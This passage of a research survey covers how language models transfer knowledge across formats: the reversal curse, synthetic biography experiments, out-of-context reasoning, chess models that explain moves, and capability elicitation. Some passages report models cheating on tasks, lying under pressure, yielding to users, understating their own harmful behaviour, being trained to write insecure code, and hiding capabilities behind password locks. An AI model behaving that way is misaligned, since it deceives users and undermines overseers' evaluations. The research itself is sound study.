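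When the prompt contained a fact in one order, GPT-3 models of every size restated it in the other order almost 100% of the time, so they could do the inference itself. This is what the training loss would suggest, because training on a sentence that names Uriah Hawthorne before describing him includes a term for the probability of the description given the name, but none for the probability of the name given the description. Berglund and colleagues call the training update "myopic" for this reason.

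In another experiment, which is closer to the difference between describing and doing, they fine-tuned Llama models on instructions for answering made-up questions, along with examples of most of the answers, and tested the models on the questions that had no example. With instructions of the form "Answer *question* with *answer*", the models gave the required answer more than 80% of the time. With "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*", they did so less than 7% of the time, probably by chance. The two instructions mean the same thing, but only the first puts the question before the answer, as in the test.

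There is also some evidence from real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten tries. This result is harder to interpret because GPT-4's training data are unknown and its chat training may discourage answers about private people. Llama base models, which had no chat training, showed the same pattern.

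The remedies that work train the model in the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got far better results on reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in a text, scored about 80% on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that reversal worked only if training had made the model predict the entity in question, and that even then the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact.

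Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the celebrity experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. As in the original experiment, the model got almost no reversals right after fine-tuning, but it got almost all of them right with the whole training set in its prompt. To improve fine-tuning, the researchers had a model read the training facts in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on reversals then rose to about the level reached with the facts in the prompt. *Latent learning* (2025) instead suggests retrieving the relevant training text and putting it in the prompt when the model needs it.

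Lampinen and colleagues also found a partial exception to the reversal curse. They built a hierarchy of 110 animals and objects from real categories, replaced the words with nonsense, and fine-tuned the model on short articles about it. Fine-tuning alone then produced some correct reversals. A model that has read "birds include eagles" in one place and "eagles have wings" in another can use the second fact to link eagles back to birds. The facts about a chess position are also closely connected, so tests on isolated facts about celebrities may be too pessimistic a guide to chess.

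### Biographies and questions about them

Turning a statement into a question is a milder change than reversing it, and people barely notice it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied this change in part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, using 100,000 invented people. A program gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and wrote a biography with one sentence per fact. The researchers trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"), and asked the same questions about the other half. The models learned the form of the questions from fine-tuning but had to get the answers about the second half from the biographies.

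| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences always in the same order | 9.7% |
| Five with different wording, in the same order | 41% |
| Five with the same sentences, shuffled | 70% |
| Five with different wording, shuffled | 96.6% |

When trained on one biography per person, the model memorised the text almost perfectly but failed when tested on another form of text. A model over five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed this test.

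In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe reading the activations after the name predicted the person's employer with only around 2% accuracy. Accuracy stayed at that level until the words just before the employer, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from everything that came earlier, including the birth date and the university, rather than from the name alone. This gives a low loss if the sentences always come in the same order, but it is little help with a question that supplies only the name. When the model was trained on five shuffled versions of each biography, the probe could read all six facts almost perfectly right after the name.

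The loss explains why shuffling matters so much. In a shuffled biography, the employer sentence comes first one time in six, and the model must then predict the employer from the name alone. Over five versions, this happens at least once for about 60% of people (1 − (5/6)^5 ≈ 0.60). The question is still in a new form, but training has now directly rewarded the link from name to employer needed to answer it.

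Two further results show that not every fact has to appear in varied forms. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half the people into the original training, instead of saving them for later, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. When they added 100,000 "celebrities" with five shuffled biographies each, accuracy for people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed. The extra text had to be of a similar kind, as general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

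Being able to recall a fact is still not the same as being able to use it. In part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) took models that could recall birth dates and majors almost perfectly and fine-tuned them on simple questions about those facts. For some of the questions, they assigned each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score. The models either answered directly or first wrote down the relevant fact, such as "October". These are the results after training on questions about 50,000 people and testing on the other 50,000:

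| Question | Guessing | Direct answer | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Which of two people has the later birth month? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| What is the remainder when the major's score is divided by 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Which of two people has the luckier major? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| What is the difference between the two majors' scores? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

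The 95.3% for even months is a modest result because there are only 12 months to learn, and the figure was 76% with 10,000 people in training. Practice with the fact written out did little to improve direct answers. Models that could give a full birth date could also fail to give the year alone, because the year had always come after the month and day in training. The models could almost never identify a person from a description, even when the question gave all six facts and asked only for a first name, unless the training biographies had put some of the facts before the name.

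GPT-4 had similar trouble in 2023. When asked which of two celebrities born between 1900 and 1910 was born first, it was right only 52.3% of the time, although it could give their birth dates. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence correctly 65.9% of the time but the preceding one only 0.8% of the time.

### Practice with the form before learning the fact

These experiments, like the chess reports, leave an ambiguity. A model that fails on an unfamiliar form of question may have learned the fact too weakly, or it may have learned the fact well but not how to produce it in that form. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separate these two explanations in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They trained two copies of a small open model, Pythia-410M, in two stages. In the first stage, one copy saw the capitals of 1,000 invented countries only in statements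 ("The capital of A is B."). The other saw the same facts in five forms, including a question, a line of dialogue and a command. In the second stage, both copies got identical training on the capitals of 1,000 new countries, given only in statements.

Both copies could then complete "The capital of X is" for the new countries more than 99% of the time. On "- Capital of X:", a form that neither had seen in training, the first copy scored 0.0% and the second 97.7%. As far as the researchers could measure, both had learned the new facts equally well, so the difference must come from practice with other facts. Training the first copy four times as long on the new facts did not raise its score.

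First-stage training helped even when it covered a different topic or used false facts. The model scored 90.0% on the list form after first-stage training on currencies, and 63.9% after training that assigned every country another country's capital. These results bear on the dispute over whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it. The model learned the new facts only from the statements, and the first-stage training had taught it how to respond to a kind of request.

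Transfer to new forms was still quite narrow. Accuracy rose only from 3.9% to 16.5% on "X's capital is" and from 0.0% to 22.7% on "X capital:". Accuracy depended most on the end of the request. Across sixteen forms tested on the copy trained only on statements, accuracy was 2% when only the last word before the answer matched the training sentence and 97% when the last four words did. Placing an unrelated passage before the request made no difference. Similarly, in the chess prompts, a trailing space or a copied game record just before the move changed how well a model played.

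In the copy that failed, Jang and colleagues then took the activations just before the answer to a request in the trained form and used them to replace the activations for the list form. This raised accuracy on the list form from 0.0% to 96.3%. Activations from a request about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), so they can't have been supplying the answer. The opposite swap cut accuracy on the trained form from 99.7% to 2.3%. In this small model, the gap of nearly 100 points between formats came from the network's state at a single position in the text, and the model had stored the fact even when it failed to produce it.

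The experiment used small models and artificial facts, and the authors warn that larger models or instruction training could change the effect. One sign of this is that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a somewhat larger model with different pretraining, answered 60.3% of the list requests without special practice.

Training on questions and answers also seems to help models learn from real documents. *Autolearn* (2026) compares fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on plain text with fine-tuning it on questions and answers made from that text. On one new fact, about a graphene substrate, the model answered correctly in 54% of attempts after training on the questions and answers, and in 16% after training on the plain text. But training on the plain text preserved more of the model's existing knowledge.

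### Putting examples into words

Almost all the evidence so far supports the argument from the loss. In other experiments, models described in words something that appeared only through examples in their training data, without being trained to describe it. Researchers call this *out-of-context reasoning* because the evidence is in the training data, not in the prompt.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". One place was really Paris, but no training text mentioned this, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. The researchers then asked which city it was. Nothing in the fine-tuning data had the form of that question. The study has four other tasks, which vary in difficulty:

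| Training examples | What the model had to state | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distances from five hidden cities | The name of the city | Right 56% of the time |
| Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are even or odd | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value |
| Inputs and outputs of 19 named functions | A definition in Python | Right for most of the simple ones, poor on more complex ones |
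| Single flips of biased coins | The bias of the coin | Low accuracy, but better than the baseline |
| Inputs and outputs of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |

In the coin task, the models were unreliable at stating whether a coin came up heads 70% or 80% of the time. But those trained on the 80% coin assigned a higher probability to the answer "0.8", and this difference alone was enough to sort 22 of 24 models correctly by coin. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks tested on both models.

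The models could also use what they had inferred. GPT-3.5 gave an average probability of 57% to the right local food for a hidden city when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. It could also work out a function's input from its output, although its training examples only went from input to output. This seems to contradict the reversal curse.

The most likely explanation is that the pretrained model already had the connections it needed. GPT-3.5's pretraining data described Paris in many forms. An easy way for the model to predict the distances is to treat "City 50337" as another name for Paris, and it can then apply everything else it learned about Paris to that label. Treutlein and colleagues explain the inverted functions similarly, since a model that has learned what x + 14 means can also invert it. By contrast, Uriah Hawthorne's connection to *Abyssal Melodies* appears only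 in the fine-tuning sentences. The explanation also fits the harder tasks, because a pair of unnamed functions doesn't correspond to any familiar concept.

Neither training nor prompting is always the better way to bring out an ability. Facts that GPT-3 could not reverse after training were easy to reverse when they appeared in a prompt. On the hidden-structure tasks, however, GPT-3.5 did worse when it saw up to 200 of the examples in its prompt than when it trained on them, though it wasn't allowed to reason in writing, which probably hurt its performance.

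Training on descriptions of a behaviour can also lead a model to adopt it. Treutlein and colleagues cite earlier work in which models fine-tuned on sentences such as "Pangolin AI responds in German" began to behave as described. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts stated in earlier training to draw conclusions about examples they see later.

### Models' accounts of their own behaviour

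In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues applied the same idea to a model's own behaviour. They fine-tuned models to make risky choices between lotteries, using no text that described the choices as risky, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of the paper's experiments with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

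The share was 100% for models trained to take risks and 85% for models trained to write insecure code. The third behaviour was a word game in which the model has to get the user to say a secret word without using the word. The share was 66% when the word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring". As a rough control, the internal change that produced risk-taking was added to a model, which then gave the right answer about insecure code only about 20% of the time. The training therefore did not just make models say alarming things about themselves.

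This may require less self-knowledge than it seems to. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many such cases fine-tuning in effect adds one constant vector to the activations, which pushes the model towards a general concept. A push towards "risk" would make a model both choose the risky lottery and write "risk" when asked about its preferences. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that a single vector was enough in their experiments. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) instead interprets the evidence as a sign that models have some access to their own internal states. For format gaps, which interpretation is right matters less than the fact that learning in one form changed answers in another.

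The results in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) are harder to explain with a vector pointing at one concept. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were fine-tuned to make decisions by giving randomly chosen weights to several attributes of each option. They could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. Training them to report weights made the reports more accurate, including for some decisions not covered by the fine-tuning.

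All of these models had just been trained intensively in one narrow behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models about behaviour they already had. They tested 12 model set-ups from six laboratories on nine evaluations, which covered behaviours such as giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. Each model estimated how often it would behave in a certain way in different situations, and the researchers correlated these estimates with the measured rates.

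| Who or what the question was about | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model itself, with the exact test items | +0.24 |
| "Capable AI agents in general", with the exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models, answering about themselves with the exact test items | +0.35 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI agents in general. The larger models were no better at identifying what was particular to them. The one clear effect of asking about "you" was that the models reported less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the model's answers partly described how it had behaved before fine-tuning.

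The test is demanding, because a model that correctly says it rarely gives in, but gives the same figure for every situation, scores zero. The results are compatible with Betley's, because "risky" is a common word for a single strong tendency, while no text describes how often a model gives in on questions about law as opposed to chemistry. When asked how often it gives in, a model apparently draws on what people have written about AI assistants.

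### What scale and written reasoning change

Evidence that larger models transfer more is mixed. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 in *Connecting the Dots*, but the two models differ in more than size. The reversal curse was as complete in GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters as with 350 million.

Models' ability to combine facts without writing out the steps also improves slowly. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives models the birth years of three people, states that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. The answer takes two steps, and all the information is in the prompt. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33.3% they would get by guessing. The ability had only begun to appear in the largest runs, and most of it disappeared when the prompt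 also contained 500 tokens of other text. Larger models trained on more data may do better, according to the study, and today's leading models are far larger than those it tested.

The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) treats the mix of training data as more important than size. Silent multi-step reasoning appears sooner when the training text contains many conclusions for each basic fact. Ordinary text often contains too few, but adding artificial conclusions can make up for the shortage. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of reasoning steps, although training on easier cases first reduces it considerably.

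Models can avoid much of this problem by reasoning in writing. Allen-Zhu and Li's models went from guessing to over 98% accuracy on comparisons of majors once they wrote the majors down. When a model writes a fact in the form it has practised, the fact becomes part of its prompt, and even GPT-3 could reverse a statement in its prompt. GPT-5 often lists the pieces before it answers a chess question, which probably helps for the same reason. Written reasoning doesn't help when the model can't produce the first step. For example, a model that has only seen the name before the description can't recall the name from the description.

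### Conditions that predict transfer

The best predictor of transfer is whether the model has practiced both forms on at least part of the material. Jang's model needed this practice for only some facts, and practice on false facts partly worked. In Allen-Zhu and Li's study, including celebrities in the training data gave the same benefit for people with a single biography. Without such practice, it helps if training has made the model predict the answer from the information in the question, as the shuffled biographies did but the one-directional sentences about celebrities did not. A model can also put what it learned from examples into words without any practice if the examples all point to a concept, such as Paris or risk, that it already connects with many forms of text.

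By these standards, chess in 2023 was a mixed case. A model trained on the internet had certainly read both game records and prose about positions, so it was unlikely to fail completely, as models did with the invented celebrities. But little of that prose would answer a question like "what stands on g1?", and game records almost never list the empty squares. The terms "white knight" and "g1" are familiar, but which piece is on which square after a particular 25 moves is not a named concept, and the model has to work it out for each game. That would roughly account for Bing's results, in which many pieces were in the right place and the mistakes changed with the form of the question.

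Jang's design could also be used to test chess models. Researchers would take a model that plays well from game records, train it to answer board questions about one family of openings, and then ask it about games from openings it had seen only as records. If a few hundred training questions were enough for it to answer correctly about the other openings, the model must already have been tracking those boards. If its accuracy were high only for the openings it had practised, the training would have taught it the answers as well as how to give them.

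## Chess models trained to explain their moves

Several groups have trained models to both play chess and talk about it. Because these groups chose the training data themselves, their results show more clearly than the 2023 reports what a model with one skill needs to acquire the other.

### Games and prose in one model

In *ChessGPT*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) further trained an open base model with 2.8 billion parameters on a chess collection that included 17.5 million Lichess games, about 8,000 books, 245,000 games with written comments, and program-generated exercises such as converting PGN to FEN. They then trained the resulting model, ChessGPT-Base, on instructions and conversations to produce ChessGPT-Chat.

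The researchers gave both models a 14-move game followed by the words "Convert the PGN to FEN". The base model copied out the game and added more moves in all three answers. The chat model put every piece on the right square all three times and got only the move number wrong. When asked for a step-by-step analysis, the base model named the wrong opening once, recommended chess software once, and repeated the game once. The chat model commented sensibly on the moves in two of its three answers.

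The base model could do the conversion, though, in the benchmark version of the task, where the instruction came before the moves. Its FEN lines were about 95% similar to the correct ones, character by character. The games and surrounding text also differed, but the position of the instruction most likely explains the contrast, because a game record usually continues with another move after fourteen moves and "15."

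Comments in PGN begin with a curly bracket, and adding this single character to the end of the prompt raised the base model's accuracy at judging who was winning from 43.1% to 53.7%. The chat model scored about 53% with or without the bracket. Conversational training had made this ability easier to reach, but it had also made the model worse at writing positions in FEN. For long games, the chat model's FEN lines were only 83% similar to the correct ones.

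Neither model played well. On a test where random moves score about 50%, the base model scored 59% as White and 52% as Black. ChessGPT therefore can't show how a strong chess model learns to explain its moves.

### Connecting a chess network to a language model

Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen by connecting Leela, a strong chess network that can't process language, to SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters and little or no special training in chess. Leela has 240 million parameters. It takes in a position as 64 squares and outputs probabilities for moves and game results.

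The connection uses cross-attention, which lets one network draw on another's activations. Let h be the language model's activations at some point in the text, and e Leela's activations for the 64 squares. The connection changes h to

h + tanh(α) · Attention(h, e),

where Attention is a weighted sum of information from the squares, with weights that depend on h. The number α starts at zero, so at first the language model works as if Leela weren't there, and training opens the connection gradually. Queen has 16 of these connections at different depths. Together they have about 470 million parameters, almost twice as many as Leela.

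In the first phase of training, the researchers kept both networks frozen. They trained only the connections and some new tokens for squares and pieces, using questions that a program could answer. There were four stages:

| Stage | Sample question | Answer | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current board | Which pieces are on the g-file? | White pawn on g2, white bishop on g5, black pawn on g7, black king on g8 | 99.97% |
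| Available moves | Which pieces can check the black king? | The white bishop on d3, by going to h7 | 98.97% |
| Future board | After White's bishop goes to h4, which pieces are on the fourth rank? | White pawn on d4, white bishop on h4 | 99.97% |
| Moves on the future board | After White's pawn goes from e3 to e4, which pieces attack or defend d5? | White's knight on c3 and pawn on e4 attack it; Black's queen on d8, knight on f6 and pawn on c6 defend it | 96.07% |

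Questions about future boards included up to eight moves. The four stages allowed for 240,000 training steps of 256 examples each, or about 61 million examples in total. That is a lot of training for questions like the first one, since Leela receives the position of every piece as input. The language model had to learn to read this information from Leela's activations.

Probes find legal moves and likely continuations in networks like Leela. But high accuracy on the later stages doesn't prove that Leela had already computed the answers, because the connections are large enough to do some of the computation themselves.

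### Turning search into explanations

Queen could now answer questions but had not been trained on any explanations of moves. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote explanations for 15,000 positions, and the researchers kept the 8,602 whose recommended move was legal and not a mistake. After training on these, Queen had a rating of 1782. From this phase on, training also updated the language model's own weights.

The researchers then ran seven rounds of a procedure that turns search into training text. In each round:

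1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It explains each of the three positions that those moves lead to. If one of these explanations recommends a mistake, the procedure starts again from that position.
3. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, combines the three explanations into one for the original position. The new explanation covers why the best move is best and what is wrong with the others, and Qwen's instructions forbid it to add any chess analysis of its own.
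4. Stockfish compares the main line of the new explanation with the model's first attempt, at the first move where they differ. The new explanation survives only if its move is better.
5. The model trains on the surviving explanations, usually about 250,000 of them.

The model thus learns to write in one attempt what previously took several explanations and an editor. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, well above the frontier models' ratings and close to that of the median grandmaster on Lichess. One round lowered the rating by 105 points, which may be chance because each version played only 32 games. The total gain of 915 points is much too large to be chance. Stockfish corrected or filtered the explanations in every round, so the model did not improve entirely on its own.

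Good prose was not essential to the gain in strength. The researchers trained a variant whose first explanations came from a program that filled in sentence templates. It rose from 2115 to 2497 after three rounds, when the main version was at 2346.

### Strong moves and weaker ideas

GPT-5.6-Sol graded Queen's explanations on the same scale as the frontier models'. Queen got 3.51 for the lines of play it discussed, the same as Sol's own explanations. For ideas, such as whether a move is a fork, Queen got 2.76, less than GPT-5.6-Luna, although Luna is rated 875 points lower than Queen as a player. In one published example, Queen describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, but Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

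Bhaskar and colleagues point out that combining explanations can't teach the model ideas it has never seen, and may pass on its errors. The question curriculum probably also matters. It covered pieces, squares, captures and checks, which the model learned to report almost perfectly, but had no questions about forks or strategic plans. This fits evidence from other training experiments that models are best at reporting what they were trained to report.

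Queen's lead also shrinks when the model has to predict how play would continue. On the puzzles that the frontier models also tried, Queen's first move avoided a mistake 91.6% of the time, nine percentage points above Gemini-3.1-Pro's rate. Its whole predicted line avoided mistakes 68.8% of the time, only two points above Gemini-3.1-Pro's. This may be because Leela processes only the current position, so the rest of Queen has to work out later positions.

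### What happens without the chess network

The language model without Leela, rated 514, was trained separately with a written list of the pieces in place of Leela's activations. It was not the finished Queen with Leela removed. It had the same question curriculum and the same explanations from Sol, but the researchers tested it before any of the seven rounds, so its rating should be compared with the Queen's 1782 before those rounds, not the finished Queen's 2697. The 514 is not really a measurement, because the study gives the same rating to a model that lost all 32 of its games. The puzzle results are more informative. The version without Leela avoided a mistake on its first move in 9.7% of the puzzles, compared with 73.9% for the version with Leela.

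Another version kept Leela but was not trained on the questions, and it scored only 1.3%. All of Leela's chess knowledge was still there, but the language model could not use it. That fits the view that a model learns a skill and the ability to report on it separately. But this version had only 2,100 training steps to learn to use its new connections, while the full version had up to 240,000 more. The result therefore shows that the connections need a lot of training, but not that the training has to consist of questions. Equally long practice at naming the best move might have worked too.

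This result is also hard to apply to the models of 2023. Leela had never learned any language, so it could not report anything until someone connected it to a language model. GPT-3.5 learned chess games and English in the same weights, and Queen's results don't show how the two are related in such a model. ChessGPT is a closer match because it is a single model, and its base version could already do the conversion when the instruction came first.

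### Putting an engine's plan into words

A language model graded Queen's explanations, but a fluent explanation can get a good grade even if it leaves out something a player needs. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) instead measured whether a description helps its reader play better. For each of 100 puzzles, Stockfish supplied a plan with its best moves against up to three opponent replies at each turn. A language model put the plan into words, and a player used the description to play the puzzle. At every turn, the test tried three opponent replies and continued with the one the player handled worst.

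The score is an estimated chance of winning from the final position, 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368·c)), where c is the player's advantage in centipawns. These are the averages for two OpenAI models as players:

| Help for the player | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Names of relevant ideas, such as "fork" | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Stockfish's plan as structured data | 0.851 | 0.602 |
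| The plan in o3's words | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The plan in o3's words, after revision by o3 | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| Stockfish plays instead | 0.877 | 0.877 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that putting a plan into words helps but loses information. When o3 wrote the description, the loss was small and disappeared after revision. The weaker gpt-oss-120b usually made its descriptions worse by revising them. Neither model needed special training to describe the plan, because the plan was already text in the prompt. Queen needed millions of training questions because its chess knowledge was in another network's activations.

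Thirty students also took the test, with 30 puzzles from a chess book. They averaged 0.437 without help, 0.513 with o3's descriptions and 0.531 with the book's own solutions. When the test used only the opponent's best reply, they averaged 0.604 with o3's descriptions and 0.573 with the book's solutions. o3's descriptions may convey the main line well but prepare readers less well for other replies, although the differences are small compared with those between students. No students received a list of ideas alone, so the poor results for such lists apply only to language models. Queen's errors about ideas could matter more to a person who wants to learn.

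### Whether reasoning in words improves play

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Most of the chess studies use a version in which an attempt with reward r gets the weight

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If one of four attempts solves a puzzle and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the weights are about +1.7 for the success and −0.6 for each failure. If all four fail, the attempts provide no training signal, so a model needs some skill before this training can help.

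This may explain the poor results in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to reason in words about chess puzzles. Even with partial credit for decent moves, accuracy levelled off at 25–30%, whereas chess networks rated about 1800 solve 66.5%. Training first on 1,000 examples of o3's reasoning made the models' analysis more thorough but did not improve the final result.

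Hwang and colleagues think the models knew too little chess before this training. Every model they tested beforehand scored 0.0% at writing the board position in FEN after one to five moves. That test would also have marked ChessGPT-Chat's nearly correct answers as wrong, but their explanation fits another group's results from supplying more chess knowledge first.

In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave Stockfish's solutions to Gemini-3-Flash and told it to write as if it were discovering them. A model with 4 billion parameters went from almost no correct answers to 40.9% after training on 39,000 of these explanations, and to 48.1% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did not help on expert puzzles, where the model solved 26 out of 100 before it and 22 after. The same model lost all 32 full games in the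 Princeton study, so its success on puzzles did not carry over to whole games.

These gains don't show that the explanations themselves help. Tang and colleagues compared different kinds of explanation, but their main experiments didn't include a model trained on moves alone. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, models that reasoned beat models trained only to copy the best move, but the reasoning models also got feedback from a strong chess network on every move they tried.

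Training on moves without prose can work very well. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) compared several kinds of text for preparing a 7-billion-parameter model for reinforcement learning. Single best moves and short sequences of best moves, both without explanation, worked best. Training on a program's accurate English account of its search through possible moves made the model worse. Much of that account consisted of stock phrases. After training on such text, a small model could predict 71% of the tokens with near certainty, compared with 29% for best moves, so it had nothing left to learn from most of the text.

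Models can also reason in chess moves instead of English. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models only on chess moves and had them write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Before reinforcement learning, training on these continuations helped larger models find a correct solution at least once in 16 tries, especially on harder puzzles. Reinforcement learning then improved their accuracy on a single try but hardly changed the results for 16 tries. The models mostly became more reliable on puzzles they could already sometimes solve, though on hard puzzles they also began to find some moves they had almost never chosen before.

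When Dionisopoulos and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the model trained on single best moves, its play improved but its explanations got worse. It often wrote an analysis and then played a move that had little to do with it. The researchers suggest that the model may choose a move first and then rationalise it. The model trained on sequences of moves played about as well, and its reasoning mostly matched its moves. That training may have carried over to explanation, because writing out a sequence is more like explaining a move than naming a single move is.

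Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether Queen was copying Leela's choice and adding an explanation. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, Queen and Leela chose different moves 538 times. That rules out exact copying, but an imperfect copy would also often differ from Leela when several moves are almost equally good. It remains unclear how much Queen's written analysis affects its choice.

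Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, tested this kind of dependence in a model that reasons silently, feeding its own activations back into itself instead of writing out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its share of legal moves from 48% to 61%, but the quality of its moves did not improve. A version that reasoned in words reached 52%, though with only about 100 test positions, this difference could be chance. When Kshirsagar replaced the silent reasoning with random noise, the model played just as well. The gain in legal moves came from changes to the model's weights, but apparently not from learning to use its reasoning.

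## How to measure a capability that depends on the format

ChessGPT's base model could convert a game record to FEN when the instruction came before the moves, but it continued the game when the instruction came after them. An evaluator who tried only the second order would have concluded that the model couldn't do the conversion. Reporting the best result from a hundred prompts can lead to the opposite mistake, because with enough prompts even a model that knows nothing will do well on one by chance.

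### The best score over many formats

Write S(f) for a model's true average score on a task under format f, and F for the set of formats that someone might try. The most that anyone could get out of the model with these formats is

C = max S(f), over all f in F.

No S(f) is higher than C, so a score under any single format gives a lower bound on the model's ability. For misuse risk, C is the number that matters, because a person who wants a result will look for a prompt that works and keep using it.

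Low scores under a few formats put almost no limit on C. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which trivial layout changes moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Suppose an evaluator draws 20 formats at random from F and the model fails under all of them. At 95% confidence, up to 14% of the formats in F could still work, since 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14. If 14% do work, someone who draws 50 formats at random will almost certainly find one. In practice the problem is usually worse, because evaluators tend to write similar prompts, while a determined user keeps improving whichever prompt has worked best so far.

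F needs a limit, since any model could get a perfect score from a prompt that contains the answers. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, suggest that a model has a capability if it performs well under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. In a test of translating French words, a prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French-English dictionary. Similarly, a chess prompt may ask a model to write out the board before it answers, but it may not list the legal moves if the test is whether the model knows them. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that this definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because there may be a good prompt nobody has found.

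The rule is right for finding out what a model knows, but it is too strict for judging risk. Someone who wants a French text in English can paste a dictionary into the prompt. An evaluator who cares about misuse should therefore allow the reference works and tools that someone misusing the model could easily get, and count them as part of the format.

### Lucky guesses

Now suppose that a test has four options per question and that the model guesses. The evaluator tries ten formats and counts a question as solved if the model gets it right under at least one of them. If the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer is

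1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 0.94.

So a model that knows nothing would appear to solve 94% of the questions.

The error is much smaller if the evaluator has to pick one format for the whole test. On 100 questions, a guessing model scores 25% on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, and the best of ten formats will typically reach about 32%. An evaluator could still mistake that score for a weak ability. Since "the best score over ten formats" could describe either this 32% or the 94% from picking the best format for each question, a report has to state which method was used.

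Choosing the format on one set of questions and scoring it on another removes the smaller error. The guessing model's lucky format has no advantage on new questions, so its expected score returns to 25%. This procedure resembles real use, where people can learn which prompts tend to work but can't pick a prompt after seeing which answer was right. It doesn't work when the format is chosen separately for each question, because that choice requires the answer key.

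A correction for chance is useful too. With n options and a raw score S, the usual formula is

(S − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n),

which turns 25% on a four-option test into 0 and 62.5% into 50%. It assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, and few models are that tidy. A model that favours option A, for example, will do better or worse than 25% depending on where the test's authors put the right answers. For the score that counts any success in ten tries, the chance level is 94%, which leaves too little room above it for a correction to be of much use.

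The third safeguard is a comparison model that lacks the skill. The evaluator tests it with the same prompts, number of tries and scoring. In chess, this could be a language model of similar size trained without game records or, for some tests, a program that picks legal moves at random. If the comparison model's score also rises during the search for a good prompt, the prompts are probably giving away answers or the scoring is too generous.

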